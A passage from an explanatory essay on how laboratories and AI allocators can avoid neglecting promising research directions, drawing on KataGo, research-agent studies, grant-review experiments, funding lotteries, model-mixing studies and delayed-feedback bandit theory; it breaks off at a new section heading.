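The last filter is how the allocator interprets failure. Suppose it gives direction A a 90% chance of being good and direction B a 10% chance, and each then fails once. With the success rates in the example, A's chance falls to 78% and B's to about 4%. To the allocator, A's failure still looks like bad luck or a coding error, while the same failure in B looks like confirmation that B is a bad direction.

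A laboratory can weaken the later filters by fixing the number of tests and the standard for success in advance. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes Praxist, a system of research agents that does part of this. Before an agent writes any code, it states which mechanism it is testing, what evidence would support or weaken the idea, and which changes would invalidate the test. The system can then check whether the finished experiment tested the intended idea, which helps distinguish a bad idea from a bad implementation.

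Such a plan does not bind the people or agents who read the results. In Praxist's stock-trading study, one change was meant to spread the portfolio over the equivalent of more than ten equally weighted stocks. It reached about eight, and Li and colleagues still presented the resulting policy because of its high return. An allocator could likewise overlook a missed target in a direction they favour and strictly enforce the target in one they doubt.

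### How blind spots survived in KataGo

The Go program KataGo shows how a prior can still limit exploration even when the designers force some of it. KataGo learns by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search examines them using the PUCT formula described earlier, and the network then trains on the results. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) explains how training pushes the search towards moves that the network rates poorly.

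At the position where KataGo has to move, the search replaces the network's probability for each move with

P = 0.75·P_network + 0.25·η,

where η is a random share that ignores the network's opinion. On an empty board, most of this randomness goes to a handful of the 361 points, so it works like a small lottery. But Wu noticed in informal tests that when the lottery picked a good move, the network's first evaluation of that move could be negative, and the search then abandoned it. The move got through the first filter and fell at early stopping.

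KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of tries to any move that has already had one:

n_forced = √(2·P·N),

where N is the number of tries in the search so far. After 600 tries, a move with P = 5% is due about eight tries, and one with P = 1% is due three or four. A move with P = 0.01% gets no extra tries at all. The guarantee costs no more than a few percent of the search, but its size depends on the network's prior. A move that the network dismisses gets a useful number of forced tries only if it is also lucky in the random draw.

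Over millions of games this worked well enough to produce a superhuman player, but blind spots remained. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked on KataGo, reported that top Go programs missed many of the key moves in the 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, because its shapes are highly unusual. The developers suspected that such blind spots arise partly because certain strategies are explored too little. One likely reason is that the random draw affects only the next move. If a plan needs several unlikely moves in a row, the later ones occur deeper in the search, where the network's own prior applies in full.

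The developers fixed this blind spot by changing where the games began. For one week, about 70% of KataGo's training games started from the problem. Most of these began at positions in human solutions or in KataGo's own preferred lines, and the rest began at the original position. The developers did not label the moves that people considered best. By the end, KataGo could analyze the problem well. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found and proposed new moves that seemed to change the result from a win for Black to a win for White.

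KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest human moves only in the last few days, so a review halfway through the week would have missed it. The experiment was a single informal run without a comparison group. The developers left open whether KataGo would have explored enough if all the special games had started from the original position and none from positions in human solutions.

KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes a later and broader version of the same fix. Between 5% and 10% of the training data involved outside positions, some of which came with a "hint", a surprising move that might be good. In those positions, the random draw always favoured the hinted move, and the search examined it more deeply. KataGo still played out the games itself and could reject the move. An allocator could similarly let outsiders choose some of the directions and use experiments to test whether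 they were right.

The new networks were possibly a little weaker than the old ones in games among KataGo's own networks. The release notes suggest that they may have had to devote some of their learning to shapes that seldom come up in such games. Nobody had yet tested whether they did better against other opponents. A research allocator that judged outside suggestions only by its usual benchmark could therefore reject a useful correction, because the benchmark may seldom include the cases the correction improves.

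This remedy also needs outsiders who know where the system is likely to fail. Go players had studied the 1713 problem for centuries and knew that the programs failed on it. A laboratory may have no comparable list of its allocator's blind spots, but it could reasonably start with directions that other laboratories pursue.

### An agent that planned to change course

An agent can recognise that it should explore and still not do it. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent ten weeks to improve a neural network that classifies images. The network had an unusual design, in which attention compares channels (the features the network computes) instead of positions in the image. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, each with a single change. It built on changes that raised the score and undid the rest.

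The agent eventually gained 27 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 21 of them came from the first change. A long plateau followed, in which only 6 of 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points. People then gave the agent access to the research literature, told it to base its ideas on published work and let it change the code more freely. The share of experiments that changed code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%. The interventions were made at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

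The clearest failure to explore came near the end, on the larger ImageNet benchmark. After one successful change to the attention mechanism, the agent tried five narrow variations on it, and all five failed. The agent repeatedly recognised the problem in its notes, writing lines such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it would propose another variation on the same mechanism. The sixth attempt used a different kind of operation and crashed because of a technical error. The agent fixed the error and reran the experiment, but this idea didn't improve the score either.

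The agent had also ignored several directions named in its written brief, including sparse attention, state-space models and learning from a larger network. Before the ImageNet phase, the researchers required bold structural ideas, made the agent assess the novelty of each one, and gave it five example directions, which included sparse attention and state-space models. The agent then tried adaptations of all five.

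The intervention changed what the agent tested, but there is no evidence that it improved the results. Of the 18 ImageNet experiments, 2 (11%) improved the score, for a total gain of 0.26 points, compared with success rates of 32 to 38% in the earlier phases. The lower success rate doesn't show that the intervention did harm, because the benchmark was harder and the network had already improved a great deal.

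Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule of keeping a change only if it helps at once. That rule makes any agent search greedily, because the agent cannot develop two designs in parallel or combine two ideas that each fail alone. They also think some of the caution came from the model, which went back to small changes after a bold idea failed, even when the rules allowed another bold attempt. They base this division on their reading of the logs from one run, without a second agent or a different set of rules for comparison.

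The run also shows why a failure should not always count against a direction permanently. Turning off two techniques that blend training images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.68 points. With a larger network and a dataset with more classes, turning on a mild version of one of them raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent returned to such settings only after the researchers told it to retune them. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each finding held and automatically repeating the most important tests when those conditions change.

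They also propose an untested remedy, the "moonshot". Every k-th experiment would have to use a mechanism that the agent had not tried before, however unlikely the agent thought it was to succeed. This would prevent the repetition seen on ImageNet, but the agent would still choose which new mechanism to try. With one moonshot in every ten experiments, a programme of 100 experiments would try ten new mechanisms. If the agent worked down its own ranking, it would not get close to the mechanism it ranked 40th. Drawing the moonshots by lottery, or from a list that someone else wrote, would stop the agent's ranking from determining which mechanisms are tried.

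### How reviewers mark novel proposals

Letting expert reviewers choose may replace one filter with another. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The study randomly assigned 150 short proposals among 142 researchers, who gave 2,130 scores on a ten-point scale. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

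They measured novelty by the standard keywords that a librarian assigned to each proposal. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjusting for the reviewer, the topic, the applicant's record and other features, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. At low levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score.

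The size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the difference was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Adding controls generally made the penalty larger, and Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjusted figure is the better estimate of how reviewers respond to novelty itself. But funders rank proposals by their unadjusted scores, and those suggest that novel proposals as a group were not at much of a disadvantage in this competition, perhaps because they had other strengths that made up for the penalty.

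The study also didn't measure the proposals' true quality, so Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average and deserve their lower scores. If the penalty is a bias, adding reviewers won't remove it, because averaging cancels only errors that differ between reviewers.

Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about 1.1 points between the closest and the most distant. Specialists in a research direction may therefore judge it most strictly, perhaps because they notice more of its problems.

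### What a lottery can and can't do

The best-developed argument for lotteries comes from a simulation in Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. Avin represents possible projects as squares on a grid. Neighbouring squares are similar projects, and the height of a square is the value of its results. Scientists finish a project, then try to move to the best neighbouring square. When their grants run out, they compete with newcomers who start at random places. Avin ran the model for 50 simulated years and added up the value of all completed projects.

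In the model's version of peer review, reviewers can judge only projects within two squares of earlier work, and the best of those get funded. Avin based this limit partly on Boudreau and colleagues' finding that scores fell sharply for proposals with mostly new keywords. A pure lottery chooses projects regardless of merit. A third method, "triage", gives half the grants to the best projects reviewers can judge and distributes the other half by lottery among projects they can't.

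On grids of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery produced much more value than peer review. When discoveries could also make nearby projects less valuable and open up new areas elsewhere, the lottery and triage did about as well as a funder with perfect knowledge of every project's current value. Peer review improved when reviewers could see further, but triage still did better when they could see four or five squares. A lottery may therefore be useful even if it allocates only part of the budget.

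Several of Avin's assumptions favour the lottery. All the scientists are equally able, and a funded newcomer can move towards better projects nearby, so a poor draw often improves. New opportunities keep appearing far from existing work. The candidates also start at random places on the grid, whereas AI proposals tend to cluster. A lottery over one model's proposals would mostly draw from that cluster, so a laboratory would need proposals from other sources to get the benefit Avin found.

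*Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) reports that the Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Volkswagen Foundation and a New Zealand technology programme already select some novel projects partly at random. Funders usually have experts screen the applications first, which makes the design a partial lottery.

The effect of screening depends on where the cut-off falls. If experts removed the ten lowest-ranked of the 50 directions in the example, the average wait for the good one would drop from 25.5 quarters to 20.5. If they removed the lowest 15, the good direction would never enter the draw. A lottery that only breaks ties near the funding line would exclude it too. *Peer Review, Innovation, and Predicting the Future of Science* argues that supporters of lotteries trust peer review too much and therefore restrict lotteries too much. That criticism is stronger for an AI allocator if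 the same model both screens and ranks the directions.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal without the agreement of the others. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes a version in which each reviewer gets one ticket per funding call, to use on a proposal that seems exceptionally promising but that the panel may overlook. The US National Science Foundation has considered a trial, according to the Good Science Project, a group that works on science funding.

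The ticket matters most when reviewers disagree. If nine reviewers give a proposal 2 out of 10 and one gives it 10, its average is 2.8, and an ordinary panel would reject it. With a ticket, the one reviewer who favours it can get it accepted. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 5% chance of strongly favouring the direction ranked 40th, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does. If the ten reviewers are copies of one model with the same information, they will mostly agree, and the chance may be little better than 5%.

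Praxist has a related arrangement for AI reviewers. Several agents with different roles, such as building on the best results or looking for weak claims, write separate assessments. A chair then turns some of their disagreements into experiments and can include a minority idea with high potential. A dissenting agent has less power here than it would with a golden ticket, because the chair decides whether the minority idea is justified.

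There is little evidence on whether such reforms improve outcomes. Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj say in *Silicon Reviewers* that the field lacks ways to test this, because experiments with real grants are expensive and raise ethical problems. They propose training AI agents to imitate past reviewers and then comparing golden tickets with partial lotteries in simulation. The simulation could show which proposals each method would fund but, as they acknowledge, not how productive the research would have been.

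### Caps on each kind of method

A cap on the share of work in any one direction limits concentration without requiring anyone to pick the neglected direction. Praxist divides its work into generations of parallel experiments. By default, no more than 34% of a generation may test the same family of mechanisms, and no more than half may change the same part of the system or build on the same earlier result. In a generation of 16 agents, the 34% cap allows about five per family, so the agents have to cover at least four families.

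The caps are strict only in the first generation. After that, they are targets for the chair, and the system issues a warning instead of rejecting a plan that lacks the required labels. This could matter a great deal, because such caps would do little to prevent agents from converging later. Anthropic's agents started with different ideas but converged after about four methods each.

Even a permanent cap leaves much of the filter in place. Praxist scores candidate experiments on quality, novelty, risk and other criteria, then picks the best ones that fit under the caps. An allocator could stay within the caps by funding the four families it rates highest, and never fund the one it ranks 40th. Caps are therefore better at preventing a rush into one method than at reviving a direction the allocator has dismissed. They also depend on how methods are labelled, because two versions of one method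 can count as separate families if someone describes them differently.

Praxist won medals in 60 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, compared with 55 for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and its recorded model costs were about a twelfth as high. But the two systems used different language models and differed in many other ways, and each went through the benchmark once. Li and colleagues also counted Praxist's highest-scoring valid attempt on each task. They report no comparison of Praxist with and without the caps, so the medal counts are little evidence of whether the caps helped.

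### The case for letting the allocator choose

Since most low-ranked directions probably deserve their rank, a reasonably good ranking saves a lot of money. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the good direction is among the allocator's top ten, and otherwise it is equally likely to be any of the other 40. An allocator that works down its list, running one full test a quarter, finds the good direction after 18 quarters on average, compared with 25.5 for the lottery. If the chance is 80%, the average wait falls to 10.5 quarters. The lottery is faster on average only if the chance is below 20%, which would make the ranking worse than random.

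KataGo's training reflects the same view of random exploration. Wu notes that the moves favoured by the random draw are bad the vast majority of the time. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced tries before the network learns from a search, unless the move turned out to be good. Otherwise the network would learn to expect bad moves just because the designers had forced the search to examine them. A research allocator could similarly record which experiments the quota had forced, so that later agents don't mistake a forced test for a recommendation.

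There is also evidence that expert rankings are informative. Nintil, a blog about science, quotes a study of NIH grants in which those with better review scores tended to have higher impact. The study calls it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications, but it could compare outcomes only among funded grants, so it could not check this directly. A ranking that is accurate near the top can still be badly wrong about a few directions near the bottom.

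One way to check the allocator is to choose part of the quota by lottery and compare the results with those of the allocator's own choices. This would be slow for large research directions. With one lottery test a quarter, the laboratory in the example would test 12 of its 50 neglected directions in three years. If one of the 50 were good, there would still be a 76% chance that it was not among the 12 tested, and the allocator's low rankings would appear to be right.

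## Does using several different models widen the search?

A lottery avoids one model's bad ranking by ignoring it. A laboratory can also use several models to propose or rank directions, in the hope that one will rank highly a direction that another ranks low. This helps less the more often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose each model has a 20% chance of considering direction B worth testing. If five models judge independently, the chance that at least one favours B is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Now suppose that half the time something sways all the models to the same verdict, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The chance falls to 44%. Ten models would raise it only to 55%, and no number of models could raise it above 60%.

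These figures assume that B is funded if at least one model favours it. If the laboratory takes a majority vote instead, five independent models approve B only 6% of the time, which is less often than a single model would.

### How far apart are ideas from different models?

Tang and Yang, who found AI research ideas less varied than human papers, also found that ideas from different models were an average distance of 0.570 apart, compared with 0.554 for the AI ideas overall and 0.599 for human papers. Mixing models would therefore close roughly a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers, or slightly less, because some pairs of ideas in a real mixture would still come from the same model.

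The choice of model can matter as much as the mixture. Qwen3-35B-A3B scored 0.572 for variety on its own, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.545. Switching from Llama to Qwen would have added more variety than mixing models did on average. Changing the framework around the model had about the same effect as changing the model, since ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart.

Mixing did better in a study of product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas with those from language models. It also used average cosine distance, but with a different embedding model, so its distances can only be compared with each other.

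| Source of 100 ideas | Breadth |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with randomly chosen personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The difference between the mixture and the students was not statistically significant. The mixture was well above the average of its four members (about 0.736) but only slightly above the best of them. Giving GPT-4o a different persona for each batch of ideas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, did nearly as well as using four models.

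The last row of the table shows that GPT-4o repeated itself far more when it wrote each idea in a separate session, with no access to its earlier ideas. Running many copies of one model in parallel may cause the same problem.

Personas and model mixing can also work together. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) first gave one model personas and then added four other models. Each step increased variety under some of the paper's methods for combining human and AI work.

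### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The best-known evidence against relying on a mixture of models comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests like those users make, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical in direction. They also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request, which came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own style, all 50 might have come from a single model.

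It is hard to know how much similarity to expect between answers. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request will share a subject and a format even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20 to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often. Some of the convergence is therefore real, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

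Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest were varied, and included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Of the 37 different comparisons they identified, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. An allocator that asks each model for a long list of directions might therefore find some neglected ones without paying for more models.

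In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on scientific hypotheses. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They then estimated the effective number of distinct hypotheses in a set of ten, which is 10 if all are completely different and 1 if all are identical.

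| Papers | Ten hypotheses from one model | One hypothesis from each of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Biology | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Using ten models instead of one increased variety by about a fifth to a quarter. That is a small gain for ten models, but the task limited variety because every hypothesis had to extend the same paper.

Bisht and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learn from much the same published literature, which leaves out most failed experiments, and because their developers then train them towards answers that human raters prefer. If so, every available model may rate a direction that the literature neglects as unpromising.

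### Shared mistakes

Similar ideas would matter less to an allocator if the models disagreed about which were good. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
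|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong probably cluster on the tempting ones too. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. But two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. A laboratory that picks the most accurate model from each company may therefore get less independence than it would expect from using different companies.

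Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, where an applicant rejected by every firm resembles a research direction neglected by every model. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably unsuitable, but having 20 firms still protected applicants from a shared misjudgment much less than it would appear to.

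Shared errors also weaken review by a second model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' answers, the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. If a model correctly favours direction B but a judge from another company underrates B, as most models do, the judge will mark the correct view as an error.

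### A mixed team that covered more ground

*DEI* is the experiment most favourable to mixing models. In it, language models write the competing programs described earlier. Its grid of program types shows how much of the range each team explored. Each team had about 250 model calls per round. In teams of four, each member sent its best program to the others at the end of a round, both as an opponent and as a possible starting point.

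| Team | Grid cells filled | Total quality across filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| One model working alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among different models widened the search, but splitting it among copies of one model did not. The copies filled slightly fewer cells than one model working alone. In the mixed teams, 42 to 48% of the programs that members received from each other belonged in a cell the receiver had not filled, compared with 9 to 35% in the teams of copies.

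The figures for quality are less certain because, according to the caption of the paper's graph, the teams of copies had the highest total. The mixed teams' best programs did better against programs written by people, but the margins were often smaller than the variation between runs. The game is also a favourable setting, because testing a program takes little compute and a program of an unusual type keeps its cell even if it is weak. An allocator that compared every direction on one score would discard many of the unusual programs that made the mixture useful.

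### Letting a bandit choose the model

Some systems treat the models themselves as options in a bandit problem. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe a system from the company Sakana AI that improves programs through repeated edits. A version of UCB1 decides which language model writes the next edit. If the new program scores s, the model earns

exp(max(s − b, 0)) − 1,

where b is the score of the program it edited or of the original program, whichever is higher. An edit that fails to improve the score earns nothing. Large improvements earn disproportionately more, so an improvement of 1 earns about 16 times as much as an improvement of 0.1.

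On a problem of packing circles into a square, this rule did better than giving each model an equal share of the edits, which in turn did better than using one model. Lange and colleagues call the rule's advantage over equal shares slight in one part of their paper and significant in another. Their single model was the small GPT-5-nano, so part of the benefit of using several models may have come from adding stronger ones.

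With a rule like this, the search can lock in on a model instead of a direction. Suppose one model is good at improving programs in direction A, and another is the only one that proposes direction B. The first program in direction B will probably score below a program in direction A that has already been through a hundred edits, so the second model gets no reward for proposing it. The bandit then learns to call that model less often, so direction B is proposed less often too.

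The optimism bonus slows this down. If two models average rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 per edit, ordinary UCB1 would still give the weaker one about 40 of the first 150 edits, the length of the circle-packing run. Over 10,000 edits, its share would fall to about 3%. The danger is therefore greatest in long programmes, or when an early reward is a poor measure of what a model contributes.

There is still a good reason to adapt the shares. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies a similar system to cosmology, reports that a bandit worked better than fixed shares because the most useful model changes during a run. Small, fast models were often good enough early on, while later refinements benefited from more capable ones.

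A second paper called *MadEvolve* (2026), on trading systems, gave each model a roughly equal share of the edits. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro improved the program in 22% of its attempts, while the other three models did so in less than 10%. Yet the best programs in all five runs descended from edits by three to five models. This is weaker evidence for using several models than it seems, because when models get equal shares, a long line of edits will usually include several of them, even if one could have made every improvement.

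### Can agents share too much?

Different models will not stay different in practice if they all react to the same early results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). He modeled scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far, sees some colleagues' results, and updates by Bayes' rule. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can lead the whole community to drop the better method. If scientists see only a few colleagues' results, some keep using the better method long enough to correct the mistake.

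*The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023) draws on this work in planning a large scientific project, and summarises the finding that less connected communities are more likely to reach the truth but take longer.

A simplified example shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose five agents test direction B one experiment at a time, and each gives up if the first three results it sees are failures. All work on B ends after three failures if the agents share results, but only after fifteen if they don't.

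| B's true success rate | Chance of dropping B with sharing | Chance without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.4% | About one in a million |
| 10% | 73% | 21% |
| 0% | 100%, after 3 experiments | 100%, after 15 experiments |

Withholding results matters most when successes are rare. It works here only because it forces more tests. An allocator could get the same protection by committing to fifteen tests in advance and letting everyone see the results.

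*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that limited sharing helps only in a small part of the range, where the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, each collects little data, and the two methods are nearly equal. Otherwise, better-connected communities are faster and about as reliable. This result fits the April experiment with Anthropic's agents, which did best when they had the fullest access to one another's findings, though that experiment did not test Zollman's explanation.

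Zollman also found that strong starting beliefs can preserve variety even when communication isn't limited. Combining strong beliefs with limited communication keeps the community divided for too long. A team of models with firm, opposing priors may therefore need to communicate more than a team with weaker priors.

Pressure to agree is a separate problem from sharing evidence. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) found that such pressure generally makes scientists less likely to choose the better action, although in some networks it can help by preserving different beliefs for longer. A team of models can share all its data without having to agree on one plan.

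### When everyone asks the same AI

O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, simulated a whole research community using one AI as a source of answers. Each of 100 scientists made 20 yes-or-no choices, representing beliefs, tools and methods. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a scientist could reach a point where no single change helped even though a much better combination existed.

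In each round, a scientist either changed one choice at random, copied a more successful colleague or asked the AI, and adopted only improvements. One version of the AI recommended four of the choices made by one of the ten most successful scientists. A personalised version tried all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommended the best one for the scientist who asked.

The AI that passed on other people's choices helped at first, but the scientists soon became alike and settled on a worse solution than they could have reached. Personalised answers gave the best long-run results when scientists consulted the AI rarely. When they consulted it often, the scientists who received personalised answers also got stuck, and the best results came from a community where only half the scientists had access to the AI.

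In a second simulation, scientists consulted the AI in place of exploring on their own, rather than in place of learning from colleagues. The community with shared answers did worst at every setting, while the one with personalised answers did best and the half-and-half community was close behind.

O'Brien and colleagues did not simulate several competing AIs, so their results don't show how many models a community needs. But an AI that passes on the choices of the most successful scientists works much like a leaderboard that every agent reads before its next proposal. Hiding the leaderboard from some agents might preserve variety and cost less than buying access to more models.

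### What a mixture costs

The most obvious drawback is that weaker models run some of the experiments. Suppose the best model's experiments succeed 30% of the time and a second model's succeed 20% of the time. Giving the second model half of the first 100 experiments loses five useful results on average. But the second model might discover direction B, where 60% of experiments succeed. Another 100 experiments there would produce an average of 60 useful results instead of 30. Using both models would therefore produce more useful results overall if it raised the chance of finding B by more than about 17 percentage points. With 1,000 later experiments, an increase of about 1.7 points would be enough.

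Since the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, a laboratory may have to use a less accurate model to get more independent answers. It could limit the loss of accuracy by using that model to propose directions and the strongest model to run the experiments, as long as the strongest model cannot veto the proposals.

Duplicated work is easier to reduce. In the test with scientific hypotheses, a laboratory that funded one proposal from each of ten models would have got the variety of fewer than four. Comparing proposals before running them takes little effort. For example, ShinkaEvolve measures how similar a new program's code is to earlier programs, and asks a language model to check any pair that scores above 0.95. Screening out near-copies in this way gave substantially better results on the circle-packing problem than testing everything.

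Slower agreement is the hardest drawback to remove, because the delay also protects a good direction from early bad luck. In the example with five agents, the agents ran fifteen experiments to reject a barren direction when they kept their results private, instead of the three they needed when they shared them. With twenty barren directions on the list, that would be 240 extra experiments.

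## Can exploration rescue research that pays off slowly?

Most of the methods described so far depend on the allocator eventually learning what a direction is worth. That is harder when research takes years to pay off and other work shares the credit. Exploration still works if the allocator eventually counts late results, though with a limited loss in performance. If the allocator stops counting too soon, or credits results to the wrong direction, more exploration can make it more confident in a wrong ranking.

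### When results are only late

Suppose again that direction A yields 0.3 useful results per experiment and direction B yields 0.6, but each result arrives only after the laboratory has started another 100 experiments. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, prove that this kind of delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it, as long as each direction's average payoff stays the same. Their bound is

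R(T) ≤ R₀(T) + Σ Δᵢ · E[Gᵢ],

where R₀(T) is the regret without delay, Δᵢ is the gap between direction i and the best one, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results from direction i that are outstanding at any one time. In the example, at most 100 results are outstanding and the gap is 0.3. The delay therefore costs at most 30 useful results, whether the programme runs 1,000 experiments or 100,000.

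Their method keeps a queue of results for each direction and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on the queues. When the algorithm selects B, it receives the oldest unused result from B's queue. If that queue is empty, the allocator keeps funding B until a result arrives. The algorithm then learns just as it would without delay, and the only drawback is the extra experiments the laboratory runs while it waits.

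A bounded loss can still be large. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a quarter and waits five years for results has 2,000 outstanding, which raises the limit in the example from 30 useful results to 600. Delay also does more harm if payoffs can change in any way, even to the allocator's disadvantage, because it then does multiply the regret in Joulani and colleagues' bound. If regret without delay grows with the square root of T, having 99 results outstanding makes the bound ten times as large.

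The allocator's choices during the wait also matter. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that an optimism bonus can waste a full delay's worth of experiments on each direction, because the allocator keeps funding whichever direction looks best until results arrive. Rotating through all the directions not yet ruled out avoids this. With 25 directions, a delay of 100 experiments and ten results needed from each direction, rotation takes about 350 experiments, while an optimism bonus could take 2,750.

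A laboratory may see only its total output, not how much each research direction contributed. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) study an allocator that sees only the sum of the payoffs arriving in each period. They find that if the allocator knows the average delay, it loses about as much payoff to delay as it would if it knew the source of each payoff. Their algorithm funds one direction at a time in long blocks, so that most of the payoffs arriving during a block come from that direction.

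Suppose the delay is ten experiments and the allocator runs 200 experiments on B right after a block on A. The first ten payoffs to arrive come from A and the other 190 from B, so B's measured average payoff is 0.585 instead of 0.6. If the allocator switched after every experiment and the delays varied, both directions would measure about 0.45. Blocks solve the problem only if they are much longer than the delay. With a delay of five years, a laboratory would have to work on one direction for 100 years to get the same accuracy.

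### When more testing strengthens the error

These guarantees assume that the allocator eventually counts every payoff it needs. Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) explain in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* that when an experiment has shown nothing so far, the allocator can't tell whether it failed or has yet to pay off. An option whose payoffs never arrive produces the same data as one that has none. If the best option is also the slowest, it will look worse than the others for a while, and only an allocator that waits long enough will recognise it as the best.

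Suppose a slow direction is worth 1.0 useful result per experiment, but only a fifth of that appears within the evaluation window, after which the allocator counts results and reconsiders funding. The allocator also credits half of what it sees to other work, so it measures the slow direction at 0.1. A fast direction is worth 0.3, and the allocator measures all of it. Each experiment spent on the fast direction instead of the slow one therefore loses 0.7 useful results, but looks to the allocator like a gain of 0.2.

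More data make this worse. If each experiment counts as either one useful result or none, the chance that the slow direction looks better than the fast one falls quickly as experiments accumulate.

| Experiments on the slow direction | Chance that it measures above 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 100 | Less than one in ten million |

UCB1 would settle on the fast direction, giving the slow one about 130 of the first 1,000 experiments and about 310 of the first 10,000. Those 310 would be the most productive experiments, and running the other 9,690 on the fast direction would forgo about 6,800 useful results. By the allocator's figures, however, the 310 would have wasted 62 useful results. Thompson sampling would also settle on the fast direction, since it updates its estimates from the same figures. Asking several models to interpret the results wouldn't help unless one of them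 questioned how the laboratory had measured those results.

An exploration quota can do some good here even if the allocator learns nothing from it. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 of its 1,000 experiments on the slow direction and the rest on the fast one. It eventually gets 370 useful results, compared with 300 if it had funded only the fast direction. But only 290 are visible at the end of the evaluation window, so the quota appears to have lost 10 useful results when it has really gained 70. A manager who trusted the figures would cancel it. If the misplaced credit went to the fast direction, its measured rate would be 0.311 useful results per experiment, slightly above its true rate of 0.3.

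### Basic research in two histories

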